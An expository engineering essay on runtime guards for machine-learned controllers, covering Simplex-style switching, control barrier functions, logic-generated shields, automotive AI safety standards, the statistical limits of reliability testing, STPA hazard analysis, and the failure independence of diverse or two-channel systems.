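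At each step, the main controller proposes one command, and the backup adds a plan for the steps after it, which should end with the machine in a state where it can safely stay. The guard simulates the whole sequence. If the sequence is safe, the guard carries out the first command and stores the rest. If it's unsafe, or if the check takes too long, the guard discards the new sequence and carries out the next command from the plan it last stored. The main controller regains control as soon as a sequence that starts with one of its commands passes the check.

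The safety proof is that the guard starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with another plan that it has checked, so it always has a safe plan, whatever the two controllers propose. A guard that rejected every new plan would also be safe, so Mehmood and colleagues further prove that the main controller keeps full control if its commands always leave a safe plan available, the backup always finds one, and the guard always recognises it as safe.

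Tests of the method used simulated F-16s that started evenly spaced around a large circle, all facing the centre. The main controller sent each aircraft towards the opposite side, which alone would have made them collide in the middle. The backup used neural networks from a collision-avoidance system for drones. Researchers had compressed a table of hundreds of gigabytes into these networks. Most analysis of the system had covered only two aircraft at a time. The guard started with a plan in which every aircraft flew in clockwise circles forever. It accepted a new plan only if the aircraft stayed at least 1,500 feet apart and ended up flying nearly level and away from each other.

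| Number of aircraft | Closest approach, neural networks without the guard | Closest approach, with the guard |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

A separation below 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision, so the networks alone failed with three aircraft and with fifteen. Both versions were safe with four aircraft, but the aircraft flew much closer to the direct route with the guard than with the networks alone, which sent them on long detours. The fifteen aircraft flew in a pattern like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

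In a test with twelve simulated robots crossing a circle, the guard also rejected the proposed plan ten times and used a stored one instead. All the robots reached their targets without colliding.

The fifteen aircraft met the 1,500-foot requirement by only half a foot. That margin was enough because the guard predicted their motion with the same model that the simulation used to move them. Real aircraft would not follow the model exactly, so a guard for them would need a larger margin.

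### Correcting the command instead of replacing it

Switching to a backup can be abrupt. A car whose guard either did nothing or braked as hard as possible would be unpleasant to ride in. Near the edge of the safe set, the guard might also switch back and forth rapidly, which can wear out the actuators. Another kind of guard changes the command only as much as needed to keep the machine in the safe set. It usually does this using a *control barrier function*, a quantity h that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. The guard limits how fast h may fall.

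For the car, a natural choice is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop:

h = d − v²/(2a)

Let u be the car's acceleration, which is negative when it brakes. The distance d shrinks at the rate v, and the speed v changes at the rate u, so

rate of change of h = −v − vu/a

The guard requires this rate to be at least −γh, where γ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall approaches zero as well, so h never becomes negative. Rearranging the condition gives a limit on the acceleration:

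u ≤ a(γh/v − 1)

For a car travelling at 10 metres per second, with a = 5 metres per second squared and γ = 1 per second, the limits are:

| Distance to obstacle | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 m | 5 m/s² |
| 20 m | 10 m | 0 |
| 15 m | 5 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 | −5 m/s² |

At 20 metres, the learned controller may hold speed but not increase it. At 15 metres, it has to brake at half strength or more, and at 10 metres it has to brake fully. If it already brakes hard enough, the guard changes nothing. A smaller γ makes the guard act earlier and more gently. With γ = 0.5, the guard would block acceleration at 30 metres.

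Most machines have more than one actuator, so many commands may satisfy the condition. The guard then solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted command closest to the one the learned controller proposed. For many machines the condition is linear in the command, which makes the problem quick to solve.

Hobbs and colleagues compared switching with correction on a simulated vehicle whose controller constantly commanded full acceleration towards an obstacle. The switching guards allowed this until shortly before the last safe moment and then applied full braking. The correcting guards, which used barrier functions, reduced the acceleration gradually and kept the vehicle slightly further inside the safe set.

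#### When the brakes are weaker than the model

Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared. Stopping from 10 metres per second then takes 16.7 metres. A switching guard still set for 5 metres per second squared starts braking only when the obstacle is 10 metres away, and the car hits it at 6.3 metres per second. With the barrier-function guard, a car holding 10 metres per second would start braking earlier, at 20 metres, but would still hit the obstacle at about 2.4 metres per second.

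Both guards' proofs are valid for a car that can brake at 5 m/s². Assuming 3 m/s² instead would make both guards safe on the wet road, but the barrier-function guard would then block acceleration from 26.7 metres instead of 20, even on a dry road, where the extra distance isn't needed. Measuring the road's grip during the drive would avoid some of this unnecessary restriction, but the guarantee would then depend on the measurement.

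### Shields generated from written rules

Some safety requirements concern the order of events more than distances and speeds, such as "after an alarm, the valve must stay closed until an operator resets it". Computer scientists can write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language with terms like "always" and "until". A program can then generate the guard from the rules and a simplified model of the machine. Researchers often call such a guard a shield, particularly when it restricts a controller that learns by trial and error.

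A small water tank illustrates the method. The tank can hold 10 units, and the level must never exceed 10. At each step, the controller orders the inlet valve to open or close, but the valve responds one step late. An open valve adds two units per step, and users take out one unit or none.

The program treats this as a game in which the users may do the worst possible thing at every step. It first marks the states in which the tank could overflow no matter what the controller orders. These are levels 9 and 10 with the valve open, since it's too late to prevent the next two units from entering. The program then looks for states in which every available order could lead to a marked state, marks those too, and repeats until it finds no more. The remaining states form the safe set.

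The finished shield blocks any order that could take the tank out of this set. It blocks an "open" order at level 7 or above if the valve is already open, and at level 9 or above if the valve is closed. A fixed trip that closed the valve at level 10 would act too late.

An engineer could work out these two thresholds by hand, but a program can do the same for thousands of states and several interacting rules. The method becomes impractical for machines with many continuous quantities. The fifteen-aircraft simulation has 240 variables, and even if each had only ten possible values, there would be 10^240 states to examine. Writing the rules is also difficult. Hobbs and colleagues quote the view that specification is arguably the biggest bottleneck in checking autonomous systems.

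### Hitachi's guard for infrastructure

In September 2026, Hitachi announced a guard for AI that controls factories, energy systems, railways and other infrastructure. The Japanese news site Mynavi News reports that the company wanted to avoid unnecessary stops, because stopping whenever a command looks dangerous can disrupt services that people depend on.

While engineers are still designing the plant, the system organises specifications and structural information into a map that AI can use, showing how equipment, functions and controls relate. Hitachi uses this map to analyse hazards and extract safety constraints, which become conditions on stopping margin, speed, acceleration and distance from obstacles. During operation, a barrier-function guard checks each command against these conditions and corrects it as little as necessary. If no correction is enough, a safety device separate from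 the AI stops the machine.

Hitachi tested the guard in a simulation of automatic vehicles working among people and other machines. The guard made 89% fewer unnecessary stops than a conventional emergency-stop system. Mynavi News gives no figures for collisions or missed dangers, so the result doesn't show how often the guard failed to stop when it should have.

The separate stop device makes the design easier for supporters of strict separation to accept. It can be a simple trip with its own sensor, and its reliability need not depend on the barrier function. It would also limit the harm if the hazard analysis missed a constraint, provided its own threshold covered that hazard. The device has to act early enough for the machine to stop in time, but not so early that it cancels most of the guard's benefit.

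### What the guarantee depends on

A guard that computes its limits with a model, an optimiser and a prediction of the future is much harder to verify than one that compares a value with a fixed threshold. Its guarantee also depends on several conditions, most obviously a correct model. Hobbs and colleagues note that a complicated model can predict worse than the simple one it replaces.

#### Bounded disturbances

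Designers can allow for some error by requiring the guard to work for every disturbance up to a stated size. Suppose wind or a slope can change the car's acceleration by up to 0.5 metres per second squared. In the worst case, braking at 5 slows the car at only 4.5. The guard therefore has to use 4.5 in the formula for h, and then subtract another 0.5 from the permitted acceleration:

u ≤ 4.5(γh/v − 1) − 0.5

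At 10 metres per second, the car now has to brake fully at 11.1 metres from the obstacle instead of 10. At that speed and 15 metres away, the acceleration limit is −3.25 metres per second squared instead of −2.5. If the designers had kept the original h and only subtracted 0.5, the guard would have required braking of 5.5 metres per second squared at the edge of the safe set, which the car can't deliver.

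A guard that relies on simulation can calculate the range of states the machine might reach, instead of a single path. Mehmood and colleagues did this for seven simulated robots, with errors in measured positions and speeds in one test and small disturbances at every step in another. The calculation took about 2 milliseconds on a laptop. However, these robots had simple linear dynamics. The range of possible positions also grows as the guard looks further ahead, so a long prediction can make the guard reject safe plans.

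The guarantee covers disturbances only up to the stated size. The wet road reduces braking by 2 metres per second squared, which is far above a bound of 0.5. Wrong sensor readings of distance or speed can also invalidate the guard's calculation, even when the model is right.

#### Enough computing time

The guard has to finish its calculation before the command is due. If it finishes a tenth of a second late, a car at 10 metres per second has travelled another metre, so the guard needs an extra metre of margin. Black-Box Simplex partly avoids this problem, because a late check only makes the guard follow its stored plan. The machine stays safe, but it may make little progress if checks keep finishing late.

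Large systems can still need a lot of computation. On Mehmood and colleagues' laptop, the F-16 simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, and the guard chose new commands every two seconds. At that speed, predicting one minute of flight takes about 1.1 seconds for one aircraft, but 16 seconds for fifteen simulated one after another. A working system of that size would need to simulate the aircraft in parallel, use faster code or predict less far ahead. Aircraft computers must also be small, light and resistant to vibration, and designers often have to fit new guards into old aircraft. These constraints are one reason to choose simple recovery manoeuvres over optimal ones.

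#### A correction that exists

Two limits can conflict even when the machine could satisfy either one alone. Suppose an obstacle ahead requires a car to brake at 2.5 metres per second squared or more, while a lorry close behind makes any braking above 1 metre per second squared unsafe. No acceleration satisfies both limits, so the guard's optimisation problem has no solution. Hobbs and colleagues advise designers to provide a backup controller for such cases. Mehmood and colleagues argue that their architecture is safer here than a pure barrier-function guard, because it keeps a safe plan until it has another. But it has a safe plan to keep only if the guard took the lorry into account before the conflict arose.

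Aircraft designers have tried two approaches to conflicting limits. A single integrated guard can search for a manoeuvre that avoids the ground, other aircraft and forbidden airspace at the same time, but it takes longer to develop and costs much more. Separate guards for each danger are easier to verify, and a switch selects which one acts first. One such system deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, so it may enter forbidden airspace when it pulls up to avoid the ground.

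#### Whether the guard is worth its complexity

Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that a guard adds parts that can fail, requires more testing and gives an intruder more to attack. They advise against using one if a simple controller can do the job, or if engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively. Otherwise, they suggest dividing the guard into a monitor, a backup and a switch, and verifying each one separately. Engineers state what each part needs from the others and what it provides, then check that these statements together imply safety.

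This division has helped Simplex gain some official acceptance. The standards organisation ASTM based its standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft on Simplex, and a later edition allowed for other kinds of guard. But Hobbs and colleagues still want engineers to have some confidence in the main controller's safety, and don't expect a guard to make an untested controller acceptable.

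## The case that limits alone cannot carry the safety argument

Hobbs and colleagues want some confidence in a controller before they put a guard around it. Some critics go further and argue that the learned part needs its own safety evidence, because many hazards lie in what it perceives and nobody can write them as a bound on its output. Others follow Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, who argues that accidents arise from interactions among parts that each meet their specification. On that view, engineers who check the controller and the guard separately will miss these accidents.

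### Harm without a fault

Functional safety standards such as IEC 61508, and ISO 26262 for cars, deal mainly with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. But a car can fail to recognise a pedestrian in a dark coat even when its camera works and its network runs as its programmers intended. Its torque and braking commands all stay within their limits, because a cap on braking doesn't require the car to brake.

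ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm of this kind under the name "safety of the intended functionality". In its terms, poor recognition of dark clothing is a *functional insufficiency*, and an unlit road at night is the *triggering condition* that exposes it.

The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. For known hazardous scenarios, engineers change the design or restrict its use, then test whether that worked. Unknown hazardous scenarios are harder because engineers have to search for them with road tests and simulation until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The evidence therefore includes an analysis of the system's insufficiencies and what triggers them, test results against targets set in advance, and a plan for monitoring the cars after sale.

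ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as PAS 8800, applies this thinking to AI. It adapts ISO 26262 to handle malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 to handle insufficient performance. It also covers some AI that ISO 21448 leaves out, such as a network that tunes an engine and doesn't need to perceive the road. The guidance applies whether the AI performs the function or acts as the safety mechanism.

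According to ISO, uses of AI vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements. Each developer instead writes an *assurance argument*, a structured case that connects a safety claim to the evidence for it. That evidence concerns the training data (which gets its own safety analysis), tests of the network alone and inside the larger system, and the software tools used to build the network. The work continues after sale, when the developer may have to retrain and reapprove the network because of field data. Because the approach is flexible, there is no general pass mark. Two developers could offer quite different arguments for similar networks, and an assessor would have to judge both.

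### Why perception is hard to assure

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US National Academies committee study of knowledge up to the end of 2024, cites an image classifier, which it calls the best available, that correctly labelled 97.0% of the pictures in a standard test. The committee compares this 3% error rate with 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, which it describes as a common baseline for safety-critical systems, and concludes that existing machine-learning methods can't close the gap alone.

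The comparison is rough. The 97% comes from a 2019 paper and appears to be the share of pictures for which the right label was among the network's five best guesses. It is also a rate per picture, while engineers often state 10⁻⁹ as a rate per hour. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour, so a 3% error rate would mean more than 1,000 mistakes an hour. Most would be harmless, for example because the network confused a van with a lorry or got the next picture right. Even a network with a thousandth of that error rate would make about one mistake an hour, and somebody would have to show that almost none of those mistakes mattered.

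The committee's other concerns don't depend on any benchmark. It warns that training favours common cases over rare ones, a concern also found in ISO/IEC's technical report. A network can also learn the wrong cue. One that distinguished bears from dogs relied on snow in the background.

The National Academies explain why an obvious remedy, a detector that raises an alarm when the network receives an unfamiliar input, will never be perfect. A network learns to represent only the features that its training task requires. If a new kind of object differs from familiar ones in some other feature, the network may represent both in the same way, and the detector then cannot tell them apart. Engineers can estimate the detector's error rate by testing it on unfamiliar objects kept out of training. But the estimate assumes that those objects resemble the new ones the system will encounter in use, and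 nobody can check that beforehand.

Restricting the machine to familiar conditions helps, but something has to detect when those conditions end. If a car is allowed to drive itself only in clear weather, and a neural network classifies the weather, the restriction also depends on learned perception.

The National Academies conclude that learned components must be redesigned to maintain a verified level of accuracy across their intended conditions and to report their uncertainty. A car that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead could then slow down and look again. A guard that receives only a steering torque can't detect the need for such caution. The National Academies committee still wants guards, and its chair, George Pappas, says that every safety-critical use of machine learning needs safety filters and guardrails (Frueh, 2025, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*).

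### Which guards can engineers assure?

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) distinguish two models that a self-driving car needs. The *local model* records the road, vehicles and people around the car, and the *domain model* describes how things behave, including braking distances and tyre friction. Engineers can write the domain model by hand and verify a guard that uses it. But if a network builds the local model, the network's errors carry over to the guard, as they would in NVIDIA's proposed system for detecting people.

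Some machines don't have this problem. An AI-controlled drone that must stay inside a block of airspace can have a fully assured guard, because conventional navigation measures its position and conventional guidance can turn it back. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that designers can sometimes make such a guard possible by changing the job. A driverless shuttle bus on its own isolated track, for instance, doesn't need sophisticated perception.

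A simple emergency brake with conventional sensing could protect a car in ordinary traffic against forward collisions, but those are only one hazard among many. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a US study that sorted 5.9 million crashes into 37 categories. They also cite American Automobile Association tests in which automatic braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and useless against sideways collisions at junctions. Some harms involve no collision. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews, and a limit on distance or braking wouldn't have prevented a car from stopping in front of a fire engine.

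The proposed design has several layers. One learned system drives, a second learned system with a different design helps check its actions, and a conventional system serves as a backup. Suppose the driving system detects an object, classifies it as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The backup can't tell a box from a rock, so it would brake hard at the last moment. The middle layer can't identify the object either, but it detects it early enough to change lanes. The middle layer doesn't have to be very reliable, because the safety claim depends on the backup and the middle layer is there to make the backup's crude interventions rare.

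Bloomfield and Rushby agree with the first group of critics about where the hazards are, but they don't rely on the critics' remedy because they think it is currently infeasible to understand a network well enough to assure it directly. Their own design is also limited, because its conventional backup can protect only against hazards that it can detect.

### Learned safety functions under EU machinery law

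The EU's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Its strictest list covers safety components whose behaviour is fully or partly "self-evolving" through machine learning, and machines with such systems built in. An outside body must take part in assessing these safety functions, whereas the makers of most machinery may do the assessment themselves.

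A network that decides when a robot must stop for a person performs a safety function and needs the outside assessment. These entries on the list don't apply to a network that only plans the robot's movements, if a conventional scanner and safety controller stop the robot. Manufacturers therefore have a practical reason to keep machine learning out of safety functions.

The regulation also bars self-evolving controllers that perform no safety function from making a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, which amounts to a legal safety envelope. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment. The machine may not change settings or rules, even while learning, if the change could create a hazard. Koelemij's rule that an AI must never be able to alter a trip setting has much the same effect.

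"Self-evolving" clearly describes a network that keeps learning after sale. The term is a weaker fit for a network that the maker trained and then froze, although the perception errors that worry the National Academies occur in both. The regulation also doesn't set a maximum error rate, so the outside body still needs a way to judge the evidence.

### How many test hours would be enough?

Defenders of deterministic limits have a strong reply to the demand for evidence about the learned part, which is that nobody can collect enough of it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out what a perfect test record can support. Suppose an observer knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another t hours is then

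t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the result is one half, so a program that has run for a thousand hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another thousand without failing. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, it must first run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing.

Testing more copies at once shortens the wait for a first failure, but not enough to make such testing practical. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission, or about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the system only just met that requirement, a single copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour, both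 times would be a tenth as long.

The 95% confidence level used for robot trials earlier takes about three times as many hours as the even-odds calculation:

| Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One copy | 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 30 hours |
| 10⁻⁷ (the upper bound for SIL 3) | 30 million | 3,400 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 34 years |

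Littlewood and Strigini show that a target of 10⁻⁹ is not excessive. Even if a critical system meets it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one failure of that system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Fixing the faults found in testing brings diminishing returns. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure less than quadrupled. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so the remaining ones take longer to find, and fixing each one improves reliability less. A repair can also introduce a new fault. Retraining a network carries more of this risk because it can change the network's behaviour on any input, which makes the hours spent testing the old version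 weak evidence about the new one.

#### Why a simple guard gets more credit

Airliners reach their targets because engineers examine the design as well as test it. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how this examination lets each hour of testing support a longer prediction. If reviewers are 95% confident that a program contains no faults, n hours without failure can support a prediction of about 10n more failure-free hours. A new aircraft type might fly 100,000 hours in its first year, so the prediction for that year would require only 10,000 hours of testing. The first year's service then supports the prediction for the second, and so on.

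A small guard can get this credit because people can read its code and check it against its requirements. Nobody can examine a large network well enough to be 95% confident that it has no dangerous faults, so its hours get no extra credit. This difference matters more to the defenders' case than the large numbers in the table, which would apply equally to a guard that nobody had inspected.

The numbers are less discouraging for cars. Bloomfield and Rushby put the US rate at a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles. To show at 95% confidence that a driverless car has no more than one per billion miles, its developer would need three billion miles (100 million hours at 30 miles per hour) without a fatal accident. Ten thousand cars driving eight hours a day would cover that distance in about three and a half years. A large company could do that, but the public would bear the risk during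 the test, and the software would have to stay essentially the same throughout. Bloomfield and Rushby also think the public may expect driverless cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stressed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that they had never proposed a fixed limit on what testing can show. Faster computers allow much longer simulated tests, but the main doubt then becomes whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct.

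The same article weakens the defenders' position on guards. It reports that there was no agreement about how reliable a program is when its developers have followed the methods IEC 61508 prescribes for a given integrity level, and that nobody had systematically recorded how often properties that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false. The reviewers' 95% is therefore partly a judgement. Strigini (2025) goes further in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, saying that the expensive analyses behind claims that accidents will be extremely rare are "so often wrong".

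The defenders of limits are right that test hours can't show that a learned component meets a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. The same is true of a guard that relies on a neural network to detect the road, however simple the rest of its code is. Its designers have to give it a conventional way of sensing the danger or accept that they can't demonstrate the rate.

### Accidents in which every part works

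Leveson's criticism would apply even to a network that never made a perception error. In her account, safety is a problem of control, and an accident happens when the people and machines in charge fail to keep a system within its safety constraints. This can happen without anything breaking. Bloomfield and Rushby call such events system failures, and say the accidents involving them include the loss of Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

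Her hazard analysis method is called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), and PAS 8800 includes an example of it in an annex. A hypothetical lane-keeping car can illustrate STPA's four steps. In this car, a network requests steering torque, a guard passes or blocks each request, and a driver supervises. The guard enforces a torque cap and, like openpilot's guard on Ford cars, blocks every request when two speed readings disagree.

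The analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. The loss here is an injury, and the hazard is that the car leaves its lane with nobody steering.

They then draw the control structure, which shows the commands and feedback between the driver and the parts of the system. The driver watches the road and a display, the network sends requests to the guard, and the guard commands the steering motor. The drawing shows that the "steering active" light on the display depends on the network's requests, and that the guard does not report its decisions.

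In the third step, the analysts take each command and ask when it would be unsafe. STPA supplies four prompts:

| Prompt | Unsafe steering in this car | Would a torque cap help? |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | No torque at the start of a bend | No |
| Given when harmful | Torque towards a parked lorry | It slows the swerve |
| Too early or too late | Torque starts after the bend has begun | No |
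| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Torque disappears in mid-bend while the driver isn't steering | Not if it stops too soon |

The last step is to explain how an unsafe command could come about, such as a loss of torque in mid-bend. On a wet road, a wheel slips, the two speed readings diverge and the guard blocks the network's requests, as specified. The network keeps requesting the right torque, but the motor receives no command and produces none. The display light correctly shows that the network is requesting torque, so the driver leaves both hands resting loosely on the wheel.

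At 25 metres per second in a bend with a radius of 300 metres, the car needs a sideways acceleration of 2.1 metres per second squared to follow the road. If the steering returns to the centre at once, the car goes straight on. With 85 centimetres to spare on each side, as in the earlier example of a car in its lane, it crosses the line after 0.9 seconds. An alarm alone would come too late for many drivers, so the analysts write a requirement with two parts:

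*When the guard blocks steering requests, it must itself alert the driver within 0.1 seconds. Unless the driver brakes or steers, it must also reduce the torque gradually from the last accepted value to zero, over at least 2 seconds.*

If the car's path straightens in proportion to the torque, the driver now has 1.7 seconds before the car crosses the line. No output cap would have imposed this requirement, because a cap allows zero torque at any moment. Limiting how quickly the network can reduce its request wouldn't have imposed it either, because the guard, not the network, removed the torque. Each part would still have passed its tests when tested separately.

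### What the defenders can take from STPA

Defenders can accept nearly all of this. The new requirement is itself a deterministic rule, which engineers could write in a few lines of code and test. In effect, engineers have used STPA to find a function missing from the guard. Separation also leaves less to find, because a fully separate trip has few connections to the rest of the plant.

They can also point out that STPA gives no failure rates, so it can't show whether the remaining risk is tolerable or which of two designs is safer. Its results also depend on who carries it out. Bloomfield and Rushby say that hazard analysis in general isn't an exact science and that even the best methods can be imperfect. They cite one group that applied STPA to a learned system for monitoring prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both. Those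 results show that STPA can find new hazards, but they don't show how many it misses.

Leveson's followers could answer that the repaired guard needs another analysis. It now keeps steering for two seconds when the car's speed is unknown. If the bend ends during those two seconds, the torque that was holding the car in its lane will start to push it out.

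## How much safety a simple guard adds to an unreliable controller

Suppose a learned controller creates a dangerous situation once in 1,000 hours, and its guard mishandles one dangerous situation in 1,000. Multiplying these rates gives one accident in a million hours, or about 114 years of continuous operation. Layer of protection analysis depends on multiplications like this, and so do many arguments for putting a simple guard around a neural network. The result is right only if the guard works as well in the situations this controller creates as in those where engineers measured it. If the controller and guard tend to fail in the same situations, accidents will be more frequent, perhaps much more.

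### Programs that fail together

Engineers first faced this problem when they tried to build very reliable software out of ordinary programs. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and a voter picks the majority answer. If two programs each fail once in 1,000 runs and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million runs.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar points whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million tests and compared the results with those of a reference program.

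Six programs never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1% of tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the number of such tests expected if the programs failed independently. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Students who had never discussed the task made the same mistakes. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which must be 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Because of this, one program failed 231 tests and another failed 37, and the first program also failed all 37 of those.

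Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had originally said that voting might be less reliable than theory predicted, not that it was useless. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that groups of three programs from the experiment were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. However, some of these groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so an engineer can learn little about one particular system from the average.

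Different AI coding agents also make the same mistakes. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to coding agents from several companies and got 48 programs that passed the 200 tests. At least two programs failed together in 429 of a million further tests, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs computed the circle through three points when the task needed the smallest circle containing them. Changing the programming language or the agent often made no difference.

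Voting among three of these programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of that reduction came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures. Without it, single programs would have averaged 173 failures.

### Why separate development isn't enough

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) builds on a model by Eckhardt and Lee. Some demands on a program are harder than others, whoever writes it. The *difficulty* of a demand is the chance that a randomly chosen program, out of all those developers might have written, fails on it.

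Suppose 99% of demands are easy and no program fails on them. On the other 1%, every program has a 10% chance of failing. A single program then fails on 0.01 × 0.1, or one demand in 1,000. Two separately written programs both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. Multiplying their overall failure rates would give one in a million, which is 100 times too low. This error occurs even though the programs fail independently on each demand, because the overall rates average over easy and hard demands before they are multiplied.

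Littlewood and Miller also considered programs that teams develop by different methods, so that each has its own pattern of difficulty:

probability that both fail = A's failure probability × B's failure probability + covariance of their difficulties

The covariance is positive if the same demands tend to be hard for both, and negative if demands that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Night may be hard for a camera-based controller but not for a laser-based guard, while thick fog may be hard for both. With negative covariance, the pair could fail together less often than independence predicts, but in practice nobody can develop enough versions of each to measure the covariance. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, also point out that experiments can't justify assuming independence when the required failure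 rates are extremely low.

Unlike a second copy of the controller, a guard only has to recognise and handle danger. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software*, found that designs with a guard still face the same difficulties as designs with two copies, in a somewhat subtler form. The difficulties remain to some extent even if the guard has no software. For a software channel beside a hardware one, *Impact of difficulty variation on coincident failure probability* gives a cautious upper bound on the probability that both fail together, but to use it engineers need to know how the hardware's chance of failure varies between demands.

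### A guard that may be perfect

The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England has two systems, either of which can shut down the reactor alone. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software, roughly three times as much as one of Darlington's shutdown systems. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. The original requirement for the primary system was a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁴, but the regulator accepted 10⁻³ after an analysis showed the risk would still be tolerable.

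*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) proposes estimating how likely the simple system is to contain any fault that could ever make it fail dangerously. Engineers usually estimate how often it fails. A system without such a fault is called "perfect", though it may still have minor defects. Hardware breakdowns need a separate calculation.

Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let pA be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that B isn't perfect. Then:

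P(A and B both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)

= P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

= pA × pB

The first line holds because B can fail only if it is imperfect. It is also very cautious, because it treats an imperfect B as failing every time A does. The second line uses independence. Whether B is imperfect doesn't change from one demand to the next, so if pA is already known, learning that B has a fault somewhere doesn't affect the probability that A will fail on a particular demand. Learning that B failed on that demand would affect it, because the failure suggests that the demand is a hard one.

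*Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two urns. The balls in the first urn are all the possible demands, and the black ones are those on which A fails. The balls in the second are all the programs that B's developers might have produced, and the black ones are the imperfect programs. Drawing a black ball from one urn doesn't change the chance of drawing a black one from the other.

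With Sizewell's pA of 10⁻³ and an illustrative pB of 10⁻², the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000. The guard reduces failures a hundredfold even though its developers are only 99% confident that it has no dangerous fault. This figure is an average over two very different cases. The system never fails from a design fault if B is perfect, but otherwise it may be no better than A alone, and the same applies to every other plant with the same B.

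#### Evidence of perfection

Evidence for a low pB comes from tests and from analysis of a very simple design, preferably including mathematical proof. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, but acknowledge that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities. If a test or proof attempt reveals even one dangerous fault at this stage, the claim fails and the developers have to replace the whole channel.

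Tests without failures help less than one might expect. Zhao and colleagues explain that a long clean record might mean that B is perfect, or only that it fails extremely rarely. In the worst case that their method allows, even an infinite number of successful tests doesn't raise an assessor's confidence in perfection. They therefore propose a weaker claim, "quasi-perfection", which means that B's probability of failure is below some tiny number ε. The bound then becomes

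ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB

where pB is now the probability that B isn't quasi-perfect. A reactor with two demands a year for 50 years would have about a 99% chance of no failure if ε were 10⁻⁴. That might satisfy the owner, but putting this ε into the example raises the bound from 10⁻⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. To preserve most of the benefit, ε would have to be around 10⁻⁶ or lower.

### What assessors don't know

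The derivation takes pA and pB as known, but assessors have to estimate both. Their estimates may be correlated even though the events are independent. For example, if A fails a test, an assessor may wonder whether the developers misunderstood what the plant needs, and may then trust B less as well.

Littlewood and Rushby argue that the only sound reason for such a link is concern about something common to both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement or shared equipment. They put all these concerns into one number, C, and assume that if a common fault exists, both channels always fail. The probability of system failure is then at most

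C + (1 − C) × pA × pB

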